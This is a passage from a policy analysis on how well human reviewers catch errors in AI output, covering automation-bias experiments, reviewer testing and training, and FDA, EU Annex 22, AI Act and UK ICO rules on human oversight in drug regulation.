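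*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, turns these conditions into practical questions. To monitor an AI, reviewers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the permission, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

| What the physician needs | In this case | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
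|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Knows what high enzymes and high bilirubin mean together | Epistemic access | Interpretation |
| Knowledge of how this AI fails | Knows that it tends to summarise each laboratory measure separately | Epistemic access | Detection |
| Access to the evidence | Can open the bilirubin file | Epistemic access | Availability |
| Time | Can compare the two files before the deadline | Epistemic access, causal power | Detection, feasibility |
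| Authority to disagree | Can change the summary or hold back the submission | Causal power | Capability |
| Motive | Wants to find the problem even if it delays the submission | Fitting intentions | Capability |

The table has no separate row for self-control. A physician who has everything it lists may still read "mild" without thinking by the fortieth summary of the day.

A reviewer would miss the liver injury in a test whichever of these was lacking. The employer can find the cause by adding help one step at a time, first providing the bilirubin file, then pointing to the relevant row, then asking what the result means. A physician who sees the danger as soon as someone points to the row needs a better display of the data rather than training on the liver.

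Authority may affect how hard people try to understand a situation, as well as what they can do about it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a human oversight experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as the requirements for moral responsibility, so a company that withholds the bilirubin file can't fairly blame the physician for missing the injury.

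Ordinary working conditions can weaken a reviewer's motive to catch errors. The same physician may be responsible for submitting the report on time, or may have to write a justification for each override but not each acceptance. Sterz and colleagues also mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs to feel needed, which would raise the false override rate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends making the work stimulating and giving people autonomy.

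Both frameworks are arguments based on earlier research, not tests. Gaube and colleagues applied theirs to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped clarify who was responsible for what, but they did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

### Better detection or more distrust?

A remedy can raise the detection rate by making reviewers reject more AI output, whether or not it is correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several interfaces for presenting advice from an AI that was wrong in 25% of trials. The table compares two of them. Its last three columns are calculated from the reported rates using the signal detection and residual-error formulas, assuming that everyone who overrode wrong advice then gave the right answer.

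| Interface | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | d′ | c | Wrong final answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.3 | 0.31 | 382 |
| C4 | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.4 | 0.56 | 331 |

With C1, participants rejected more bad advice than with C4, but they also rejected more good advice and would have ended up with more wrong answers. A company that measured only detection would still choose C1. Participants' ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) was about equally poor with both interfaces. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have produced 250 errors, fewer than participants would have made with either interface. The researchers concluded that richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI, but not how well they recognised its mistakes.

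### Knowledge of the subject

The evidence fairly consistently suggests that reviewers who know the subject better catch more AI errors, but it compares groups of people and does not test whether teaching them more would help. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents at the higher of two training levels had about one-eleventh the odds of showing automation bias. Only 20 residents took part, so the true difference could be much smaller.

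Expertise can also help people catch AI errors when they are no better than others at the task itself. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Without AI, the two groups did not differ significantly on the questions the AI would get wrong. When shown the AI's wrong answers, tutors were still wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the public.

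### Warning people that the AI can err

Warnings are easy to add, and Vicente and Matute tested them in three experiments where people classified tissue samples by colour. The AI was wrong about all 10 samples of one type and right about the other 50. The table shows the share of those 10 samples that participants misclassified with the AI's advice visible.

| Experiment and message | Not warned | Warned | No AI |
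|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 29% | 13% | – |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 29% | 20% | – |
| 2: AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 30% | 17% | – |
| 3: Same message as in experiment 2 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest a real gain in detection. Warned participants did about as well as the others on samples where the AI was right, so they had not simply become distrustful. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy, but the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, the general warning had almost no effect while people had the AI's advice, although the same message had worked in the second.

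The warning may have had some effect after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, warned participants then misclassified 15% of the same type of sample and unwarned participants misclassified 24%, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI. The warned group no longer differed significantly from the people without AI, but it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either. The participants were students and online workers, and the two online experiments lasted about 14 minutes, so we cannot conclude from them how a warning affects a professional who has seen it every day for a year.

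A reviewer can also know roughly how often an AI is wrong without being able to tell when it is wrong. In the first experiment, people who had received no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet they followed its wrong advice most often. A warning on the summary of adverse events might persuade the physician to open the laboratory files, but it would not explain why the bilirubin matters.

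Warnings can also cause false overrides. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people warned about bias were less likely to trust a fair model. A permanent disclaimer like Elsa's has a related weakness, since it is the same on right and wrong outputs.

### Practice on the AI's mistakes

People can use an AI without learning its weaknesses. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an AI's advice only if they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right. A physician could check an AI's summaries for years without such feedback, because nobody reports back on the errors that got through.

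Training on known errors can provide the missing feedback. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey used a simulated industrial control system with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though not completely. More checking should lead to more caught errors, but this finding is about how thoroughly people checked, not how many errors they caught.

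Results for professionals are less encouraging. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues taught students about automation bias before a flight simulation. The students became less likely to follow the computer's wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events it failed to report. The following year Mosier and colleagues tried similar training on professional pilots and found no effect. On-screen prompts to verify the computer's information did not help the pilots either.

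One possible reason is that general lessons about automation bias don't teach people what to look for. The physician would probably learn more from five past summaries in which the AI had failed to connect results from different files, each paired with the correct reading. But this might only help the physician catch that kind of error, so a test should include others.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

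Judging first is meant to prevent anchoring. In a 2021 online experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion about food. Participants either made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, had to ask for it, or had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants disliked the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy demanding thought.

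Reviewers who make their own judgement first can still be misled by an AI's answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis before they saw the model's answer. When that answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. Every physician followed this order, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse if they had seen the model's answer first.

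People may also cling to a wrong first judgement. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* suggests that radiographers might do this because they trust AI less than students do. Time is a bigger problem, because a physician who reads every laboratory file before opening the summary has little use for the summary. A compromise would be to answer one important question first, such as which participants' liver results need an explanation, and then check whether the summary mentions them.

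### Explanations and confidence scores

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that make people consider the evidence for themselves from those that help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. Explanations and confidence scores mostly belong to the second group. An explanation could help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

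The largest of the medical experiments found that explaining the AI's predictions did little to protect clinicians from its errors. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases with chest X-rays. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also showed which parts of the image had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased answer, although the estimates were extremely imprecise.

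Explanations can cancel out the advantage of expertise. The tutors in *AI Knows Best?* resisted wrong answers better than the public when shown only the answer, but not when also shown the AI's written reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the liver case, the AI could truthfully explain that it wrote "mild" because all three enzyme results were below a certain level. That explanation would make the summary more convincing without revealing the bilirubin result.

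Confidence cues have done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that confidence ratings and coloured lights raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points. These cues came from three language models of different families, not from ChatGPT itself. The gain was among trained professionals, but the score does not separately measure the errors they caught.

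Such cues help only if they flag enough of the errors. Suppose a physician catches 60% of errors without them. With the lights, the physician studies red statements closely and catches 90% of the errors among them, but skims the green ones and catches only 20%. The overall detection rate rises to 69% if 70% of errors have a red light, but falls to 55% if only half do. Three models that all read the enzyme file without the bilirubin file would probably give the word "mild" a green light.

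### Links to source passages

Links to sources should help because people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If a summary contains 40 statements and finding the source of each takes three minutes, a full check takes two hours. If links cut each search to 30 seconds, the check takes 20 minutes, and a reviewer is far more likely to finish it.

Pointing reviewers to a passage does not ensure that they judge it well. In *AI Knows Best?*, highlighting within the text had no notable effect on how often people followed wrong suggestions. A link can also draw attention away from what the AI left out. If the sentence about mild enzyme rises links to the enzyme table, the physician will find three mild rises there and move on. Linking to each participant's full laboratory record instead would make the check slower, but the record would show the bilirubin.

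### A second reviewer and a lighter workload

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also compared pairs of students with students working alone, and the pairs were just as likely to follow the computer's mistakes. The later study of pilots found automation bias persisted in professional crews. But the members of each pair shared one computer aid, so these results are not evidence against having a second reviewer work blind from the original data.

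Adding a second reviewer can also make the first less motivated. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. A company could avoid this by making one physician responsible for the summary and another for an independent list of serious liver results.

The evidence on workload is old but direct. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had 40 people run a flight simulation in which an automated system watched for faults and sometimes missed them. People who also had to steer and manage fuel often failed to notice the missed faults, especially when the system's reliability stayed constant. People whose only task was to watch for faults caught them very efficiently. The participants were not professionals, and a gauge is easier to check than a toxicology summary. *Human-AI Collaboration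 in Healthcare* lists time pressure among the reasons clinicians accept wrong suggestions, but that doesn't show how many more errors a drug reviewer would catch with half as many files.

### What a completed course proves

A training certificate doesn't show that someone can catch errors in a particular AI's output. DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that flawed ChatGPT advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan, even though they had taken a course that was required to include hands-on practice in evaluating content. The later trial with coloured lights required at least 10 hours of instruction, and its physicians still did better with extra cues.

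Neither trial had an untrained group, so the courses may still have helped. The size of the harm from AI errors is also uncertain. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the first trial's result as a 14-point drop relative to unassisted physicians, but the comparison group had error-free advice from ChatGPT. That advice may have raised the comparison group's scores and so account for some of the 14 points.

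Completing a course is weak evidence that a reviewer is competent, mainly because nearly everyone completes it. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 reviewers can meet the required detection rate, and 95% of those 60 and 90% of the other 40 finish the course. Of the 93 people with certificates, 57 (61%) are competent, barely more than the 60% among all reviewers. If the company instead used a planted-error test that 80% of the competent reviewers and 10% of the others passed, 48 of the 52 who passed (92%) would be competent.

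Training is still worthwhile where a proper test is impractical. A small firm with two reviewers and an AI tool that it uses a few times a year may not be able to assemble hundreds of checked statements, and nobody may yet have collected a new tool's errors. The reviewers still need to know what the tool is for, where the source files are and how to stop a bad document, which a course can teach quickly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also cites recent work suggesting that physicians may benefit more from language models after training in AI, though that is not evidence that they catch more errors.

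*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and the firm can make its training more informative by including a short exercise of this kind. Six errors planted among twenty correct statements would be enough to reveal a serious weakness. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would miss three or more of the six less than 2% of the time, so anyone who misses that many probably needs help. A good result is much weaker evidence of skill, because a reviewer who catches only 60% of errors would still find at least four of the six more than half the time.

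## What do current rules require of the people who check AI?

Most of the rules that bear on AI in drug regulation require only a reviewer or a trained reviewer, and several of them are not yet in force. A name on an approval form shows that a company has a reviewer, and a certificate shows that the reviewer has taken a course. To show that the reviewer catches errors, the company needs something like a test with planted errors.

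### A warning letter about AI-written documents

In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company told them it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records (the standard instructions for making each product). In a warning letter dated 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), FDA told the company that it had to review such documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with manufacturing rules. Its failure to do so violated section 211.22(c) of the federal drug regulations. According to ISPE, no earlier FDA enforcement action had contained a section on the inappropriate use of AI.

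AI was only one of the company's problems. The investigators also found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a well-run manufacturer whose staff approved AI drafts too quickly.

Purolea had also sold drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. Checking each statement the AI had written would not have revealed this omission, so the company needed a reviewer who already knew the rules.

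FDA told the company that if it resumed production, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit would have to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The agency did not specify what that person should know about the process, how long a review should take or how the company could show that its reviews worked. It did advise the company to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation, but that was because of the violations in general.

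The FDA was stricter about Purolea's suppliers. The company had relied on certificates of analysis, in which a supplier reports its own test results for an ingredient, and the FDA objected that Purolea had not established the reliability of those tests "at appropriate intervals". A manufacturer that relies on a supplier's tests therefore has to keep checking their reliability, but the FDA did not ask for a similar periodic check on the person who clears AI output.

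The letter went to one company, but the regulations it cites apply to all makers of finished drugs. By late May 2026, Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, had made the same point to the whole industry. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes his remarks from the trade publication Inside Health Policy. Davis said that an "expert" from the quality unit must review, clear and authorise AI output before anyone acts on it. He added that the FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a manufacturing violation, and described over-reliance as using AI in place of expert judgement, regulatory knowledge or quality oversight. "Expert" is a higher standard than "authorized", but Davis does not explain in the quoted remarks how a company would demonstrate expertise.

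The National Law Review article discusses how much review is enough. One possibility it raises is requiring less review as the AI's validated reliability rises. Without a clear rule, it argues, quality staff who could be blamed for a violation have little reason to review less.

Reviewing less of an AI's output could leave most of its errors in place. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 statements and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in what they read. Reading everything would remove 6 errors on average, but reading a random fifth of the statements would remove only about 1. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the remaining errors could do to a patient. As written, the FDA's demand covers "any output", so it does not allow reviewers to check only a sample.

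The lawyers also suggest that the FDA might set up a voluntary programme to assess AI tools for manufacturing, much as it already qualifies drug development tools such as AIM-NASH, the liver biopsy tool. The programme would spare each manufacturer from validating the same software, but manufacturers would learn little from it about how well their own staff check the output.

The FDA's draft credibility guidance asks companies submitting evidence about a drug to consider how well the human-AI team performs, but the guidance is not binding.

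Neither the manufacturing regulations nor the credibility guidance covers the FDA's own staff. The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21 deals with high-impact AI in federal agencies. The health department's inspector general is already auditing the department's AI governance against federal requirements.

Baser points out that American rules on paying for care are firmer about who must review decisions. Since February 2024, private Medicare plans have been barred from denying a patient admission based on an algorithm alone. A California law from the same year requires a licensed physician to review decisions about whether care is medically necessary. A licence is evidence of medical training, but not of the ability to notice when an algorithm has wrongly recommended a refusal. By contrast, Baser notes that only voluntary position statements apply to AI that produces the evidence on which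 coverage depends.

### Europe's draft rules for drug factories

*Annex 22* is a draft addition to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, consulted on the draft jointly with the European Commission. It covers AI models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a model that accepts or rejects vials.

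Clause 3.3 covers models that advise a human operator, who makes the decision. If the manufacturer has reduced its testing of such a model, it should define the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance", as it would for any other manual process. Under Clause 10.5, the manufacturer should also keep records of the human review. The operator may have to check every output, depending on the risk and how well the manufacturer has tested the model.

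In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari explains that a manufacturer can test the model less, but must then document and monitor the person checking it as part of the process. Bhandari considers the second task harder, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

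Annex 22 would require a manufacturer that relies on its operators to provide more evidence about them, whereas under the FDA's credibility framework, relying on human review could reduce the evidence a sponsor has to provide about the reviewer.

Clause 3.3 still has two weaknesses. It applies only if the manufacturer has reduced its testing of the model, so it would not require a company that tests the model fully to monitor its operators, even if they kept overruling correct outputs. The word "consistent" also describes reliability rather than competence. The comparison with other manual processes is more promising, because an EU inspector could reasonably expect operators to pass a qualification test like the one for people who inspect injectable drugs by eye. But the PIC/S draft does not set a detection rate or require planted errors.

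Clause 4.3 could produce some of the missing data. Under it, a model should do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well its people were doing. If human inspectors catch 85% of defective vials, the model has to catch at least 85%. But this standard applies only to the model, not to the model and its operator together. Suppose a model catches 86 of 100 defective vials and an operator wrongly returns 5 of those to the batch. The model meets the standard, but the new process catches only 81, fewer than the 85 the inspectors would have caught.

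Even an operator who checks every output can miss errors that show up only when many outputs are compared. One of Bhandari's clients had an AI tool that rated the risk of production faults, and the quality team found each rating plausible and approved it. Months later, a site-by-site review of the ratings showed that one site's faults had always been rated medium or low, although some should have been high. The site did packaging, but the tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it gave low scores when it could not find words such as "sterile". This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it supports the draft's separate requirement that manufacturers monitor whether a model is still receiving the kind of data it was built for.

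Most of the draft does not apply to language models. PIC/S says that companies should not use them in critical applications. In other applications, staff with adequate qualifications and training should be responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable. The EU could therefore forbid some uses that the FDA would allow with review. If a drug specification counts as a critical application, a company in Purolea's position could satisfy the FDA by having its quality unit check the specification the AI drafted, but would break the EU rule however good the check was.

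This prohibition may not last. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI in medicine manufacturing, and the agency invited experts to give evidence on 30 June 2026. If the final version allows it, the clauses on operators will cover many more people, including those who approve AI-drafted procedures.

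The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. EMA said in February 2026 that it expected a final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of European medicines regulators, put publication in early 2027. Annex 22 was still a draft when Bhandari wrote on 4 November.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act goes further than the other laws in describing what the people who oversee AI should be able to do, though only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 mainly requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too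 much.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The law lists competence separately from training, so a training certificate alone should not be enough. These requirements also cover much of what the company physician in the liver-injury example needed, including the authority to hold back a submission.

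Neither article specifies how to prove any of this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether that person can recognise a wrong output. The awareness duty has a similar problem, because a provider could supply a warning about AI bias that changes very little, as happened in one of Vicente and Matute's experiments.

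The Act is more specific about some systems that identify people from biometric data. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Even for these systems, nobody has to measure how often the two people catch a false match.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education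 and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

It is unclear whether the tools that medicines regulators use on their own work will count as high-risk. Pinsent Masons explains that a system can qualify if it is a certain type of regulated product, is a safety component of one, or matches a description in Annex III. An assistant that summarises drug applications for an agency's scientists does not obviously meet any of these conditions. How the agency uses it could matter, since the Commission's draft guidelines emphasise a system's intended purpose, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. EMA records that in June 2026 the regulators' data steering group asked Commission staff to analyse what the Omnibus meant for medicines regulation.

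The European drug industry's trade body, EFPIA, argues that AI used solely for medicines research and development is exempt from the Act. If that is right, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to many of the models that produce evidence for drug applications. The exemption would not obviously cover AI used by a regulator, because assessing a company's application is not the same as doing research.

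An agency that decided its assistant was not high-risk could still assign competent reviewers and test them. It would also be sensible to write down the reasons for the classification. IAPP says most teams have opinions about whether a system is high-risk, but few have a written, approved decision.

### Audits of human review in the United Kingdom

UK data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. If an organisation says a person makes the decision, that person's review must therefore be meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, warns that automation bias can make a review meaningless and so put the organisation in breach. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which is not a legal interpretation, similarly recommends that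 organisations in the EU treat a system as if it were acting alone if staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

This law has limited reach in drug regulation because approving a drug is not a decision about an individual. But it could matter for a model like the one in the FDA's Drug A example, which determines which trial participants can go home after a dose.

The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, lists ways to meet the regulator's expectations. Organisations should give reviewers suitable training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. They should log each override and the reasons for it. They should also have a written test plan that sets the sample size, the target accuracy and the error they will tolerate, and report the results to senior management.

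Much of that plan is about people testing the AI for accuracy and bias, so an organisation could follow it carefully without testing the people. The guidance's section on errors that reviewers introduce comes closer to testing them. There the ICO expects organisations to be able to review a decision again, for instance if there is "one rogue human reviewer", and suggests testing the process on a sample of decisions. It also mentions "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives misleading information to see whether the reviewer's contribution is meaningful. This resembles planting errors, but the ICO presents it only as an option to consider.

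The guidance is not a law, but the ICO's auditors can use it to judge whether an organisation complies with one. Its practical advantage over the AI Act is that it names records an auditor can ask for. An override log is easy to inspect, but an auditor needs the AI's error rate to interpret it.

### Checklists or tests?

In their 2025 paper on compliance, Langer and colleagues turn Article 14 into sample checklist items. An auditor could ask whether the overseer has heard about the tendency to trust AI too much, whether they have had training in the system's limits, and whether there is a stop button. Even a small company could answer these questions from its files in an afternoon, without hiring a psychologist.

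It is hard to know when such a list is complete, because the auditor could add questions about the overseer's skills, shift length or cases per hour, each in more or less detail. A longer list would cover more of the conditions for good review but still would not show whether anyone catches errors. The physicians in Pakistan, for example, would have passed the item on training, yet flawed advice lowered their scores.

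An empirical test would measure directly whether overseers catch errors. Langer and colleagues also suggest comparing different arrangements, such as two ways of explaining the AI's output, to see which helps overseers more. The main drawback is the time required. At ten minutes per statement, a test with 29 planted errors of a single kind and 250 correct statements would take one reviewer more than 46 hours. A department of 20 reviewers would need about 930 hours, not including the time experts spend preparing the material.

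Tests also need people who know how to design experiments. A result from one setting may not hold in another, so several studies may be necessary before anyone can recommend a particular design. Some duties also have no agreed right answer. The AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights such as fair treatment, but fairness has several definitions, and a system cannot satisfy them all at once. This problem is smaller in drug regulation, where testers can look up the correct dose in the trial report.

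Langer and colleagues propose combining checklists with tests, for example by running a test when a checklist does not give a clear result. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A company with trained reviewers, a stop button and a clear organisation chart would never have to run the test. It would be safer to decide whether to test based on what depends on the review. A company that uses its reviewers as a reason to test the model less, as Annex 22 would allow, should test those reviewers whatever the checklist shows. For a tool that tidies meeting notes, a checklist may be enough.

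Technical standards could settle some of this by defining what makes an overseer competent and how to measure that competence. Langer and colleagues named two that were still in development in 2025: the Trustworthiness Framework of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard that was then a committee draft. Companies with systems in the Annex III fields will need to know what counts as competent oversight by December 2027.

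### Why regulators leave the method open

European regulators plan to write their guidance on AI in drug-safety monitoring as questions and answers, a format EMA says is meant "to allow flexibility while experience continues to evolve". In early results from a survey, regulators and companies considered human oversight the most critical topic for the guidance. A public consultation should follow in the second quarter of 2027. The AI Act calls for oversight measures in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

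A fixed standard could do harm, since a false rejection rate that manufacturers can tolerate for vials would ruin a document. Tasks also differ in what they require. Langer and colleagues note that supervising an autonomous vehicle takes hours of sustained attention, while overseeing hiring software may call for training in ethical reasoning. A demanding test could also be too expensive for a company with only two reviewers.

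Critics reply, in the words of Langer and colleagues, that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", a point that draws on earlier work by Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues. The danger is greatest when the audit happens afterwards. A company that gave its physicians three minutes per summary could say that the AI was accurate and the physicians experienced, and the auditor would have no agreed figure by which to judge that explanation. Vague rules also hurt careful companies. A small firm without a compliance department may avoid a useful tool because it cannot tell whether its review would pass.

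The critics' argument is stronger, because regulators can leave the method open and still demand evidence. Annex 22 already does this for models. PIC/S lets each manufacturer choose suitable measures and pass marks for its model, but requires it to document and approve them before testing starts. The same rule for reviewers would let a company set its own targets for detection and false override rates, as long as it recorded them before testing and then reported whether its reviewers met them. An auditor could still dispute the figures, but the company could no longer invent a justification after seeing the results.

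The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Status | Duty | Evidence demanded about the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug manufacturing regulations, as the FDA applied them to Purolea | Makers of finished drugs | In force | An authorised member of the quality unit reviews and clears AI output | None specified in the letter |
| FDA credibility guidance | Sponsors and others who use AI to produce evidence about drugs | Draft as of September 2026, not binding | Consider the performance of the human-AI team | Team results, in proportion to the model's risk |
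| Annex 22 | Drug manufacturers under EU rules | Draft, with publication expected in early 2027 | Monitor operators' training and consistent performance if model testing is reduced | Records of review and monitoring, with no set detection rate |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | No method specified |
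| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk AI | Applies from the same dates | Assign overseers with competence, training, authority and support | No method specified |
| ICO audit guidance | Organisations under UK data protection law | Current guidance, not itself a law | Use qualified, trained and independent reviewers with manageable caseloads | Override log and test results, with mystery shopping as an option |

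## When is human review the wrong safeguard?

Almost all of these rules are based on the assumption that a person should check the AI, and they differ mainly in what that person has to do. Some critics think the check can do more harm than good. Others would keep a person in charge no matter how few errors that person catches.

### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, while others call for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do any of the checking these policies assign them. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States do override algorithms, but often to detain people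 the algorithm would have released.

He also argues that the promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look safe and moves the blame to whoever was meant to check it. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) makes a similar argument about doctors. If an AI flags a thyroid nodule that a doctor considers harmless, accepting the result could lead to unnecessary treatment, but overriding it means extra paperwork and makes the doctor liable if the AI turns out to be right.

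Green would require agencies to justify a high-stakes algorithm in a written report before they adopt it. They would have to show that the use is appropriate and that people can oversee the tool, based on experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should make most of the decisions, because too much human involvement could make them worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

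Much of this evidence concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge cannot look up the answer, unlike an FDA scientist checking a citation. Green also accepts that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, and he says that how much oversight could achieve is an open empirical question. Because experts in several fields have failed at similar tasks, his evidence supports making the agency prove that its drug reviewers succeed, but it does not show that they will fail.

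Public approval would be harder to arrange for drug regulation because applications contain trade secrets. But the FDA could publish its reviewers' detection and false override rates without revealing anything about an application.

### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewers

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that adding a doctor to correct a superior AI is likely to make its results worse. They rely partly on the finding that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the human. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (*Medical Economics*, 2026) reports their two explanations: experts distrust algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and they lose skill as they use AI.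 On this view, a company should spend its money on a better model and automated checks instead of reviewers.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who judged whether others were lying were 76% accurate with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. They would have done better by accepting all of its advice.

When an AI makes very few errors, human review can add many more than it corrects. Suppose an AI gets 0.5% of outputs wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of those errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects 15 of the 50 errors and adds about 100 new ones, raising the total error rate from 0.5% to about 1.3%. At that detection rate, review adds more errors than it corrects if the reviewer wrongly changes more than about 0.15% of correct outputs.

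That calculation assumes that every error is equally harmful and that no false override is undone. The next table relaxes both assumptions. Its last column counts each AI error as 10 times as harmful as each error the reviewer adds. In the third row, a second person rechecks each change, undoing 90% of the false overrides and, by mistake, 10% of the good corrections.

| Arrangement | AI errors left | Errors added by review | Total errors | Total harm |
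|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| One reviewer | 35 | 99.5 | 134.5 | 449.5 |
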